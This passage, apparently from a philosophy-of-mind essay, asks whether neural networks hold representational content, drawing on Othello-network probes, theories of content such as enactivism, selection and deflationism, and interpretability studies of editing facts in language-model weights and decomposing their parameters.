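The dispute is therefore more about processes than vehicles. The early rules all contribute to one set of 64 squares, which the later rules use. Fodor's answer to Dennett's chess example applies here, since a system can represent the board explicitly while its rules are merely built in. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for common structure among the directions themselves, using tensor products like those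 in the John and Mary example. If the network binds squares to their states in this way, its board has parts in the weaker sense that networks can satisfy.

Comparisons between games also suggest a shared encoding of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules, such as standard Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions found with standard Othello changed the predicted moves in the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions. A further variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The average cosine between its directions and the standard ones was only 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best rotation of random directions.

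Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a less favourable conclusion by retraining Othello networks on small new tasks. Each task gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so lists of moves that led to the same board shared a label. A network that generalises by board should treat such lists alike. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 with Othello training and 0.708 without it. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.843 to 0.624 with Othello training. When the researchers retrained another kind of network to output the board, many of the boards it got wrong had exactly the same legal moves as the true board, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to find those moves.

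These results are compatible with the probe results. Retraining changes the weights, so it tests what a network learns most easily, whereas the probes and interventions test which vehicles it has before retraining. But the network can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the board directions late in the game still produced the expected moves, with 0.112 errors per board compared with 1.988 without the change, so the network still uses its board representation at that stage.

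Training data also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that a network trained on human championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that leads to the same board. Li and colleagues' own championship network chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of its squares. That network had only about 112,000 games to learn from, so its weaker board state may be due to the human players' strategies, the shortage of data or both.

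For the network trained on random games, the evidence of a vehicle is about as good as such evidence gets. The network has a direction for each state of each square. Researchers can change the represented state of one square at a time, and the predicted moves change to match the edited board.

### Why covariation isn't enough

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, could accept all of this and still deny that the directions have content. Their main argument is the hard problem of content, which Mendes Gonçalves (2025) sets out in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad* as follows. A scientific account of content has to start from something found in nature, usually covariance. One state carries information about another if the two go together lawfully or reliably enough. But covariance alone does not supply the conditions of satisfaction that content has,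 which allow a belief to be false or a perception inaccurate. Hutto and Myin conclude that covariance does not constitute content and that nobody has found another natural ingredient that does.

The direction for "yours on E6" nearly always occurs with an opponent's disc on E6, but occasionally it occurs when the disc is the player's own. These cases look like mistakes, but a more complicated description removes the error, as with the oval and circle in the same-or-different puzzle. The direction covaries without exception with the condition that either E6 is yours or the position is one where the network errs. Landau and Keren trace this difficulty to Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light causes the same state that dogs do, covariance alone can't determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

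The interventions don't remove the difficulty, because changing a valve's setting also has predictable effects. Most of them also made an accurate state inaccurate, whereas Harding's test for misrepresentation requires making an inaccurate state accurate. A researcher would find a position where the network predicts an illegal move, correct the square it has wrong and check whether the illegal move goes away. Even then, a critic could still reply that the repair is just another causal effect.

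Hutto and Myin limit their claim to what they call basic minds, roughly perception and action that don't depend on language, and accept that thought which does depend on language has content. The Othello network fits neither category well. It doesn't perceive or act. It was trained on lists of moves, which are a public notation, but a program generated the 20 million games, and the network has never taken part in a practice of using the notation. On their view, it is hard to see how its states could have content.

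Marcin Miłkowski accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard in setting this limit, because if covariance can't produce content in basic minds, it can't in speakers either. Mendes Gonçalves finds only a tentative answer in their work, an appeal to language as a public system that social practices sustain. Miłkowski's criticism is fair, but it doesn't solve the hard problem of content. It means that Hutto and Myin also need a source of correctness conditions besides covariance.

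### Selection in training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose selection as the missing condition. On their account, which follows mainstream theories of content in biology, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

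The way the Othello network learns shows how selection could work. For each move in a game, its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that move. Suppose a position has four legal moves, each equally likely to come next. The best the network can do is give each a probability of 25%, for an average penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that it has one disc wrong. It gives one legal move only 1% and divides the rest equally among the other three and an illegal move, which is 24.75% each. The average penalty becomes

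−(3 ln 0.2475 + ln 0.01) / 4 ≈ 2.20

Training changes the weights to reduce this penalty, so it tends to keep weights that produce an accurate board. It kept the direction for "yours on E6" because the direction occurred when the opponent had a disc on E6. When it occurred with my disc there instead, it raised the penalty, so those cases did not help preserve it. Selection therefore favours the simple content "yours on E6" over the disjunctive content "yours or mine on E6", and when the direction occurs with my disc on E6, it fails at what training selected it for.

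Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about chatbots that developers have trained further to give accurate answers, because success then depends on the facts. They think training on prediction alone may also be enough in some cases, most plausibly with board games. The legal moves depend only on the board and on whose turn it is, so a network that has the board wrong will tend to predict worse. But with ordinary text, a network continuing an essay by someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia does better by predicting "Sydney".

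On this account, having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content. It isn't necessary because text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it, much as most people know about quarks only from books and teachers. It isn't sufficient because a model that receives images might learn only patterns among pixels. A language model also doesn't gain content by sending commands to a robot's separate control system if the robot's successes and failures play no part in the model's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière find recent models for robots more interesting because their training connects perception and action with success.

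Many enactivists would object that training is the wrong kind of selection to give the network's board states content. In the version of enactivism Mendes Gonçalves defends, norms come from an organism's activity in keeping itself alive, so things can go well or badly for the organism itself. The Othello network does not keep itself alive, and a wrong board state is bad only by the standard of a penalty that Li and colleagues chose. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the penalty shaped the network whether or not anyone cared about the result. This is enough to establish a standard of success, but it does not show that the network has anything at stake.

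### Thermostats and chance duplicates

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, objected that simple controllers also meet their two conditions. A thermostat, for example, meets both. Its metal strip bends as the room warms up, and the manufacturer chose the strip because its bend carries information about the temperature. If someone holds a match to the strip in a cold room, the heating turns off. By the two conditions, the strip has misrepresented the room's temperature.

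It is better to accept that the thermostat has a little content than to exclude it because an engineer chose its parts deliberately, whereas nobody chose the Othello directions. Humans set the standard of success in both cases, and it would be odd if a state lost its content because its designer understood it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that content doesn't require a mind, understanding or consciousness, so attributing a little to a thermostat is less absurd than it sounds.

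Content explains more in the Othello network than it does in the strip. The strip has one effect, which is fully explained by the fact that it bends and breaks a circuit. In the Othello network, each square affects many possible moves in combination with other squares, and someone who knows what the directions stand for can predict the result of changing any of them, even when the resulting board could not occur in legal play. A deflationist would accept this advantage, since it concerns only how useful the content is for explanation.

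A chance duplicate of the network raises a different problem. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created accidentally by lightning. Theories that base content on history imply that Swampman's thoughts have no content. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but thinks Swampman would acquire content as he learned from feedback. A random number generator could likewise happen to produce the Othello network's weights. If its weights stayed fixed, this duplicate would never learn, so on Shea's view it would never acquire content. Yet every probe and intervention would give the same results as on the original, and we could predict the duplicate's behaviour equally well by describing it in terms of squares and discs. So although history can explain why the original has its board directions, it can't explain why those predictions work.

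A radical enactivist can also accept the selection story and deny that selection produces content. Evolution selected hearts because they pump blood, and a heart that stops has malfunctioned, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. The board direction is a better candidate for content than a heart, because its function is to match the state of a particular square, and failing to match looks much more like being wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on whether truth requires more than a function of matching. Hutto and Myin think it does, and their position doesn't depend on anything that could be measured in the network.

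It is also unclear what the direction has the function of matching. The network receives only moves, and the moves determine the board. So whenever the opponent has a disc on E6, the list of moves also has the complicated property of putting one there, and training can't favour either content over the other. The impossible boards reduce this doubt a little. No legal list of moves produces them, but the network still predicts the right moves, so its later layers must combine the squares freely instead of recognising whole games. But each square's state could still stand for a property of the moves. Board games are the clearest case for selection by prediction because only the rules and the moves matter in them. For the same reason, they are weak evidence that a network trained only on text can represent something beyond the text.

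### Content as a gloss

Egan is a realist about vehicles and a deflationist about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, summarise the version of her view in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. On this view, a theory of a cognitive system first identifies vehicles, which are real physical structures with causal powers, and then specifies which mathematical function they compute. Scientists add an "intentional gloss", which connects the computation to the world and to whatever they want to explain. They need this gloss in practice, but Egan holds that it isn't part of the theory proper and doesn't describe a real relation between the vehicle and the world.

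For the Othello network, the vehicles are the directions. The function takes 64 entries, each 1, −1 or 0, and returns a list of permitted moves. In the gloss, 1 means my disc, −1 means your disc and 0 means an empty square. Mendes Gonçalves argues that this approach dissolves the hard problem of content, because nobody has to derive content from covariance if it is a tool of the scientist. He thinks enactivists could accept internal representations on these terms.

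Mace and Roskies doubt that realism about vehicles fits this view of content. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for signals that correlate with a feature of the task, then revise the vehicle and its supposed content together. Mace and Roskies argue that content can't be a mere gloss if researchers need it to find the vehicles. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles as well or a realist about both vehicles and content.

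The history of the Othello network supports the view that researchers assume what a network represents before they find how it does so. Li and colleagues assumed that the network represented pieces as black or white, and found only a nonlinear code. Nanda and colleagues tried "mine" and "yours", and found simple directions in the same network. Sparse autoencoders pick out directions before anyone says what these mean, but Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. Later autoencoders have done better, though researchers still judge them by comparing their features with the board.

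This doesn't refute Egan, because a description can be needed for a discovery without being true or appearing in the final theory. Once researchers have found the directions, they can specify them by their numerical values and effects without mentioning discs. Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might do this, but reply that Egan also means to describe how the science works.

Othello is an unusually easy case for Egan, though. A researcher can describe the change from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" mathematically, as a change in how 64 entries are filled in, and Egan counts mathematics as part of the theory. The gloss then adds little, because the game's world is hardly more than a table of numbers. A language model's direction for the Golden Gate Bridge can't be redescribed this way. To explain why it responds to both a photograph of the bridge and a sentence about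 it in Greek, a researcher has to mention the bridge.

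## Editing single facts in a language model's weights

The Othello network's record of the board lasts for only one input. A language model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle has to survive between inputs, so it must be in the weights. If this knowledge has a separable vehicle, someone should be able to change it by changing the weights that carry it. A successful edit would remove the old content, update whatever follows from the change and leave everything else alone. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also change the model's answer about which country it is in, but not where the model places Pike Place Market. Ramsey and colleagues' argument against propositional modularity suggests that a network with distributed storage would fail this test.

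### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the place where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes it lose the answer.
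3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points.

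Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Restoring the feed-forward contributions at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

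Causal tracing measures activations, so it shows where information about Seattle appears but not which weights supply it. Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the weights by trying to rewrite them.

### Rewriting one table of weights

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second table of weights in a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values, like the three-pair store described earlier. The key k is the block's hidden activity at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer when the block outputs it. ROME then changes the table W to

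W′ = W + (C⁻¹kᵀ)(v − kW) / (kC⁻¹kᵀ)

The term v − kW is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C is the sum of kᵢᵀkᵢ over the keys already in use, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that other keys use heavily. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this pattern can reveal which layer someone has edited.

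Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the key for Pike Place Market is (1, 1), and each value gives a score for Seattle and a score for Paris. A table W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) gives the reading (1, 0), or Seattle, for both. To move the Space Needle to Paris, we need its reading to be (0, 1), so v − kW is (−1, 1). C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹kᵀ is (1, −1) and the denominator is 1. The change therefore has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new table has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The reading for the Space Needle is now (0, 1), and the reading for the market is still (1, 0).

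Without C, the change would follow the Space Needle's own key and move the market to Paris too. C can't always prevent such side effects. Suppose the table also stores the Smith Tower, another Seattle landmark, with the key (1, 2). This key is twice the market's key minus the Space Needle's, so no change to the table can move the Space Needle and leave the other two unchanged.

| Landmark | Before | Edit without C | Edit with C, two landmarks | Edit with C, three landmarks |
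|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Smith Tower | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Not stored | (1.2, −0.2) |

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, one at a time. After the edit, the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. They also tested prompts about similar subjects that share the old answer, where side effects are most likely. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one on 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit, which is a smaller drop than a holist should expect.

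But ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. It therefore changes something narrower than a belief, closer to what comes to mind when someone mentions the Space Needle.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, for 652 facts that the six-billion-weight model GPT-J could state correctly. If a fact has its own place in the weights, edits should work best in the layer where tracing locates it. But in layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.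 The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, and much of it probably came from the last layer. However, the result also held for other editing methods and other measures of success, such as performance on paraphrases. It held even when the goal was to erase a fact rather than replace it, when knowing the fact's location should help most.

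Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information accumulated in others. They wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They concluded that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored. This undermines Meng and colleagues' use of ROME to confirm their tracing results, but it doesn't show that facts have no location.

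The best layer also depends on the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught invented facts to Llama-3.1-8B by training small additions to its weights. The model correctly answered 32% of direct and reworded questions when they trained only early layers, 52% when they trained only late layers and 90% when they trained all layers. But the model was 24 percentage points better at not applying a fact where it didn't belong when they trained only late layers than when they trained all layers. They caution that such patterns show where changes work well and aren't evidence of isolated modules.

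### One mask for many edits

If several layers hold the same fact, an edit to one layer may leave the fact intact in the others. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this happens with ROME and its successor, MEMIT, which changes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. They say the edits suppress the old fact without erasing it.

They tested this with a mask, a table of 1s and 0s that they multiplied entry by entry with the edited weights, so that a 1 keeps a weight and a 0 sets it to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own set of edited weights, to make the model prefer the old answers again. The training also penalised the mask for removing more than a tenth of the weights and for moving the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not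 used in training. For MEMIT, they trained and tested the mask on separate batches of 1,000 simultaneous edits.

| Method and model | Weights set to zero | Old answer preferred, training edits | Old answer preferred, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
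| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one at most 7.2% of the time. The 82% for ROME on GPT-2 XL is close to a full recovery, because in Meng and colleagues' tests even the unedited model rated the true answer as more likely only about 78% of the time. With the mask, the model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's for 77% of the new edits, so the mask did more than weaken the new answer. For kinds of fact absent from the mask's training, such as a new relation between a person and a place, the mask made the old answer more likely than the new one again in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA.

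The mask only sets weights to zero and was never trained on the test facts, so the edited model must still have contained their old answers. This is strong evidence that ROME and MEMIT usually fail to remove the old content.

Holmov and colleagues' explanation of how the edits work is less certain. In GPT-2 XL, the edited block's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and later attention layers passed on much more of it than usual. The mask removed this excess, while the later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. In LLaMA, however, the average probability of the edited answer was only about 0.02%, so many of those edits may have done little more than reorder two unlikely words. When Holmov and colleagues tried to make new edits with the mask already in place, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the mechanism necessary, but more than a third of the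 edits succeeded without the masked weights.

### Layers built to store facts

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, approached the problem from the other side and built feed-forward blocks to store known lists of facts. They also proved a general result about such blocks. Take F example inputs xᵢ and the block's outputs yᵢ for them. As long as the examples are varied enough, the block's output for any input z is

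output(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

where K measures how similar two inputs are after the block's nonlinear step. Every such block is therefore equivalent to a store of keys and values, with one term for each example.

This doesn't give each fact its own vehicle, because the same weights can be written as a different sum using a different set of examples, as with the three-pair store. Garcia and colleagues also argue that a block with a separate neuron for each fact would store far fewer facts than language models do with the same number of weights. Facts in an efficient model therefore probably share neurons.

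Facts that share weights can still be edited separately. The blocks that Garcia and colleagues designed multiply pairs of signals, which can separate keys that a single table can't. If a hidden layer turns each landmark's key (x, y) into (x², xy, y²), the three keys become (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4). None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so an edit to the next table can change the Space Needle's stored location without changing those of the other two landmarks.

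Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing block into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model around it, using 16,384 book-author pairs. To edit some of the facts, they trained a new block on the whole revised list and swapped it in. They compared this with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which only allows changes in directions that the keys of other facts don't use.

| Method | New facts correct, 2% edited | Other facts kept, 2% edited | New facts correct, 10% edited | Other facts kept, 10% edited |
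|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the block | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 89.6% | 98.1% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| MEMIT | 64.3% | 99.0% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.9% | 83.4% | 0.1% |

ROME inserted most of the new facts but destroyed almost all the others. MEMIT preserved the others, but it inserted only 64% of the new facts when 2% of the list changed and almost none when 10% did. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, so its failure to preserve the other facts after 328 edits (2% of the list) is weak evidence about whether a single fact is separable.

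The success of swapping shows that a model's whole store of facts can be separate from the rest of the model, but not that each fact is separate from the others, because the new block contains every fact, changed or not. Ramsey and colleagues produced Network B in the same way, by training again on a longer list.

Garcia and colleagues also had to prevent the rest of the transformer from helping to store the facts, for example by fixing some of the attention weights. In a related test with fewer restrictions, the models stored two to eight times as many facts, apparently because the attention weights held some of them. Ordinary language models have no such restrictions, so we have little reason to expect a fact to stay in one block.

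### Facts that follow from the edited one

After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine. The edit seems to have affected more than one sentence, but a model that merely associates Curie with medicine would write similar text. A better test is to ask the model questions whose answers require the new fact as a premise.

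In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, but with ordinary training instead of ROME. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the models some questions about the fact itself and others that required applying it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer both strictly, by whether it was correct, and leniently, by whether it contained the fact.

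When the models trained repeatedly on the same statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one. The models could often state the fact in reply to a question without answering the question. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Some of these examples spelled out consequences of the fact, but varied restatements without worked applications also reduced the gap, from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

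This could also explain why ROME edits often fail to carry over to related facts. Holmov and colleagues attribute the failure to suppression, but ROME also chooses its value using a single prompt about the fact, which resembles training on a repeated statement. An edit that optimised the value over varied prompts might carry over to more related facts, even if it still left the old fact in place.

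O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model twenty facts, one after another. Afterward, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it usually still assigned the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. A median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. As with Holmov and colleagues' mask, a model's failure to give an answer didn't show that the content was gone.

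An edit that changes a fact but not its consequences can be consistent with separable vehicles. A model may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States. If so, changing the first fact would leave the second unchanged because the two are stored separately, as they would be in a classical database with two entries. The failure is a stronger reason to doubt that the edited item is a belief, because people who change their minds about the city usually change their minds about the country too.

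### Failed edits and missing vehicles

Some edits fail for reasons that have nothing to do with how a model stores facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Gemma-2 preferred the new answer only 45% of the time. AlphaEdit's calculation ignores a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the feed-forward block's output, and they suspect this caused the failures. On four other models, over 97% of the 2,000 edits succeeded. After 5,000 edits, the success rate on all four was 48% or 49%, about what guessing between the two answers would give, but on GPT-J it was back at 98% after 10,000. If the weights had run out of room for separate facts, more edits shouldn't have helped. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out an error in the evaluation.

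To show that a fact has no separable vehicle, a researcher would have to prove that no permitted change to the weights could remove it cleanly. The landmark example includes a small proof of this kind, which relies on the Smith Tower's key being a weighted sum of the other two keys. But that proof applies to one table and fails when the hidden layer multiplies its inputs. Nobody has given a similar proof for a fact in a whole language model.

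Successful edits are also limited evidence that the old fact had a part of its own in the edited block. ROME's optimiser creates the new value from scratch, so success shows that the block can hold a new item without much effect on neighbouring ones. Current methods can usually change one answer with little effect on unrelated answers, but they are much worse at removing the old content and only partly update what follows from it.

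These results fit a model that stores several copies of a fact in different layers at least as well as they fit a model with no separable facts. The classical view can accept several copies, since computers also store backups, but Fodor would still need each copy to be a distinct part of the model. To look for such parts, a researcher would have to find the weights in every layer that help produce "Seattle", remove their contribution and check that no mask or further training on other facts restores the answer. ROME can't do this because it starts from the new fact to be inserted, not from how the model's weights are already divided.

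## Splitting a language model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a method for finding the parts that a network's trained weights already consist of. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply it to a whole language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. If they succeeded, weights can have separable parts even in a network that spreads everything it learns over many weights. It would still be unclear whether those parts represent anything.

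### One table as a sum of components

The method writes each table of weights as a sum of outer products, like the three-pair store, plus a remainder:

W = v₁ᵀu₁ + v₂ᵀu₂ + v₃ᵀu₃ + … + Δ

Each outer product is a component. Given an input x, it adds (x·v)u to the output, so v is the direction it reads and u is the direction it writes. The sum can have more components than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the table that the sum of the components leaves out.

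Any table can be written as many different sums. The three-pair store is the sum of its three key-value products, but it also equals

W = (5, 3, 3, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (5, −1, 3, −3)ᵀ(0, 1)

This sum is shorter, but every key needs both of its components, whereas in the sum of key-value products each key needs only one component and the other two contribute zero. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a decomposition in which each input needs as few components as possible, so they would prefer the key-value products. The weights alone don't determine which pairs they store, and this criterion partly solves that problem by also taking the network's usual inputs into account.

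To find out which components an input needs, the researchers train a second network to give each component an importance g from 0 to 1 at each position in a text. They then multiply every component by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

W(m) = m₁v₁ᵀu₁ + m₂v₂ᵀu₂ + m₃v₃ᵀu₃ + … + m_ΔΔ

A component with importance 1 always stays intact, while one with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The model's predictions should remain the same no matter which unimportant components shrink or disappear. The remainder always has importance 0.

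Removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once can leave the model working even if some of them matter. Suppose someone adds k₁ᵀ(5, 5) and −k₁ᵀ(5, 5) to the three-pair store. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the reading for k₁ by (5, 5), so both matter for that key.

Allowing any combination also stops the method from creating a special component for every input. For example, if a table copies two numbers unchanged, the component (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ(0.6, 0.8) alone gives the right output for the input (0.6, 0.8). But if a component made for the input (1, 0) is also present, it adds (0.6, 0), and the output becomes (1.2, 0.8). Sparse autoencoders don't have this constraint, which helps explain how a larger dictionary can replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square".

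The training loss has five terms, and the constants β set their relative strength:

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_few + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | Changed predictions under masks chosen to do damage | Unimportant components really are removable |
| L_rand | Changed predictions under random masks | The same, for ordinary combinations |
| L_few | The sum of gᵖ over all components, for a positive p | Few components matter for each input |
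| L_freq | The sum of gᵖ log₂(1 + the component's total use) | Each component does one simple job |
| L_Δ | The size of the remainder | The components add up to the original weights |

The frequency term is needed because one outer product can handle two different inputs. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur together, and both should produce (1, 1). A single component, (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1), handles both, but so do the two components (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 1) and (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 1). Each input needs one component either way, so L_few is the same for both options. If each input occurs seven times, L_freq is lower for the pair, at 2 × 7 log₂ 8 = 42, than for the single component, at 14 log₂ 15, or about 55.

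Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they say that no principled, general measure exists. This is a problem for Fodor because the weights are the same under both descriptions. Unless something else about the network is a reason to count two vehicles rather than one, the number of vehicles depends only on the penalty.

### Results on a small model

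The model has 67 million weights in four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed 24 of its weight tables, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 components, but only 9,972 came into use. On average, 205 of these mattered at each position.

The researchers then ran the model on the components alone. They also expressed each result as the share of its original training that the model had needed to predict text equally well:

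| What remains | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Components under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The components together nearly reproduce the model, but using only the few that supposedly matter for each input gives noticeably worse predictions. The researchers cite a figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced just one layer of GPT-4, but comparisons between such different models are rough.

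Deliberate attacks did more damage. After an optimiser had searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Some combinations of components classed as unimportant are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that full robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can exploit slight interference among many inactive components. That is a reasonable position for engineers, but it makes separability a matter of degree.

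Parameter decomposition had mixed results against transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although the transcoders overfitted to their objectives and the weight components did not. The methods differed more clearly when the number of available components varied from half to four times the original number. Parameter decomposition consistently used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, whereas the transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity. This is good evidence that the model limits how finely parameter decomposition can divide it.

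Consistency across random seeds is less impressive. Bushnaq and colleagues compared full decompositions from different seeds, matching each component with its closest counterpart. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the average cosine was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions. These matches are closer than chance, since the best match among a few hundred random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and Gerasimov and colleagues required at least 0.7 to count two autoencoder features as the same. An average also doesn't show how many components recur almost exactly and how many don't recur at all.

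### Components that span several attention heads

Researchers who study attention usually treat each head as a unit. They would call one head in the model's second layer a "previous token head" because it places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this behaviour comes mainly from a pair of components, one in the table that produces queries and one in the table that produces keys. Both components have weights in several heads and are important at nearly every position.

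Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component in that layer had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour. The component is therefore spread over several heads but has its own effect. This counts against inferring that causes are inseparable because their storage is distributed, this time in a trained language model.

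Another query component in the same layer has a high activation on most occurrences of verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", because it needs a suitable key to attend to. It often attends to an "it" in an earlier sentence that is unrelated to the verb. This looks like a mistake, but it could also be how a crude mechanism normally works.

### How the model predicts "her"

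After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the components it didn't need, which left 150. They then estimated how strongly each component directly influenced the others:

influence = (sensitivity of the target to the source) × (activation of the source) × (importance of the source)

One of the two main paths starts at "princess". First-layer components respond to the word, attention in the last layer carries the result to the position of "lost", and a component there raises the probability of "her". Removing that component makes "his" the top prediction. The other path starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow the verb.

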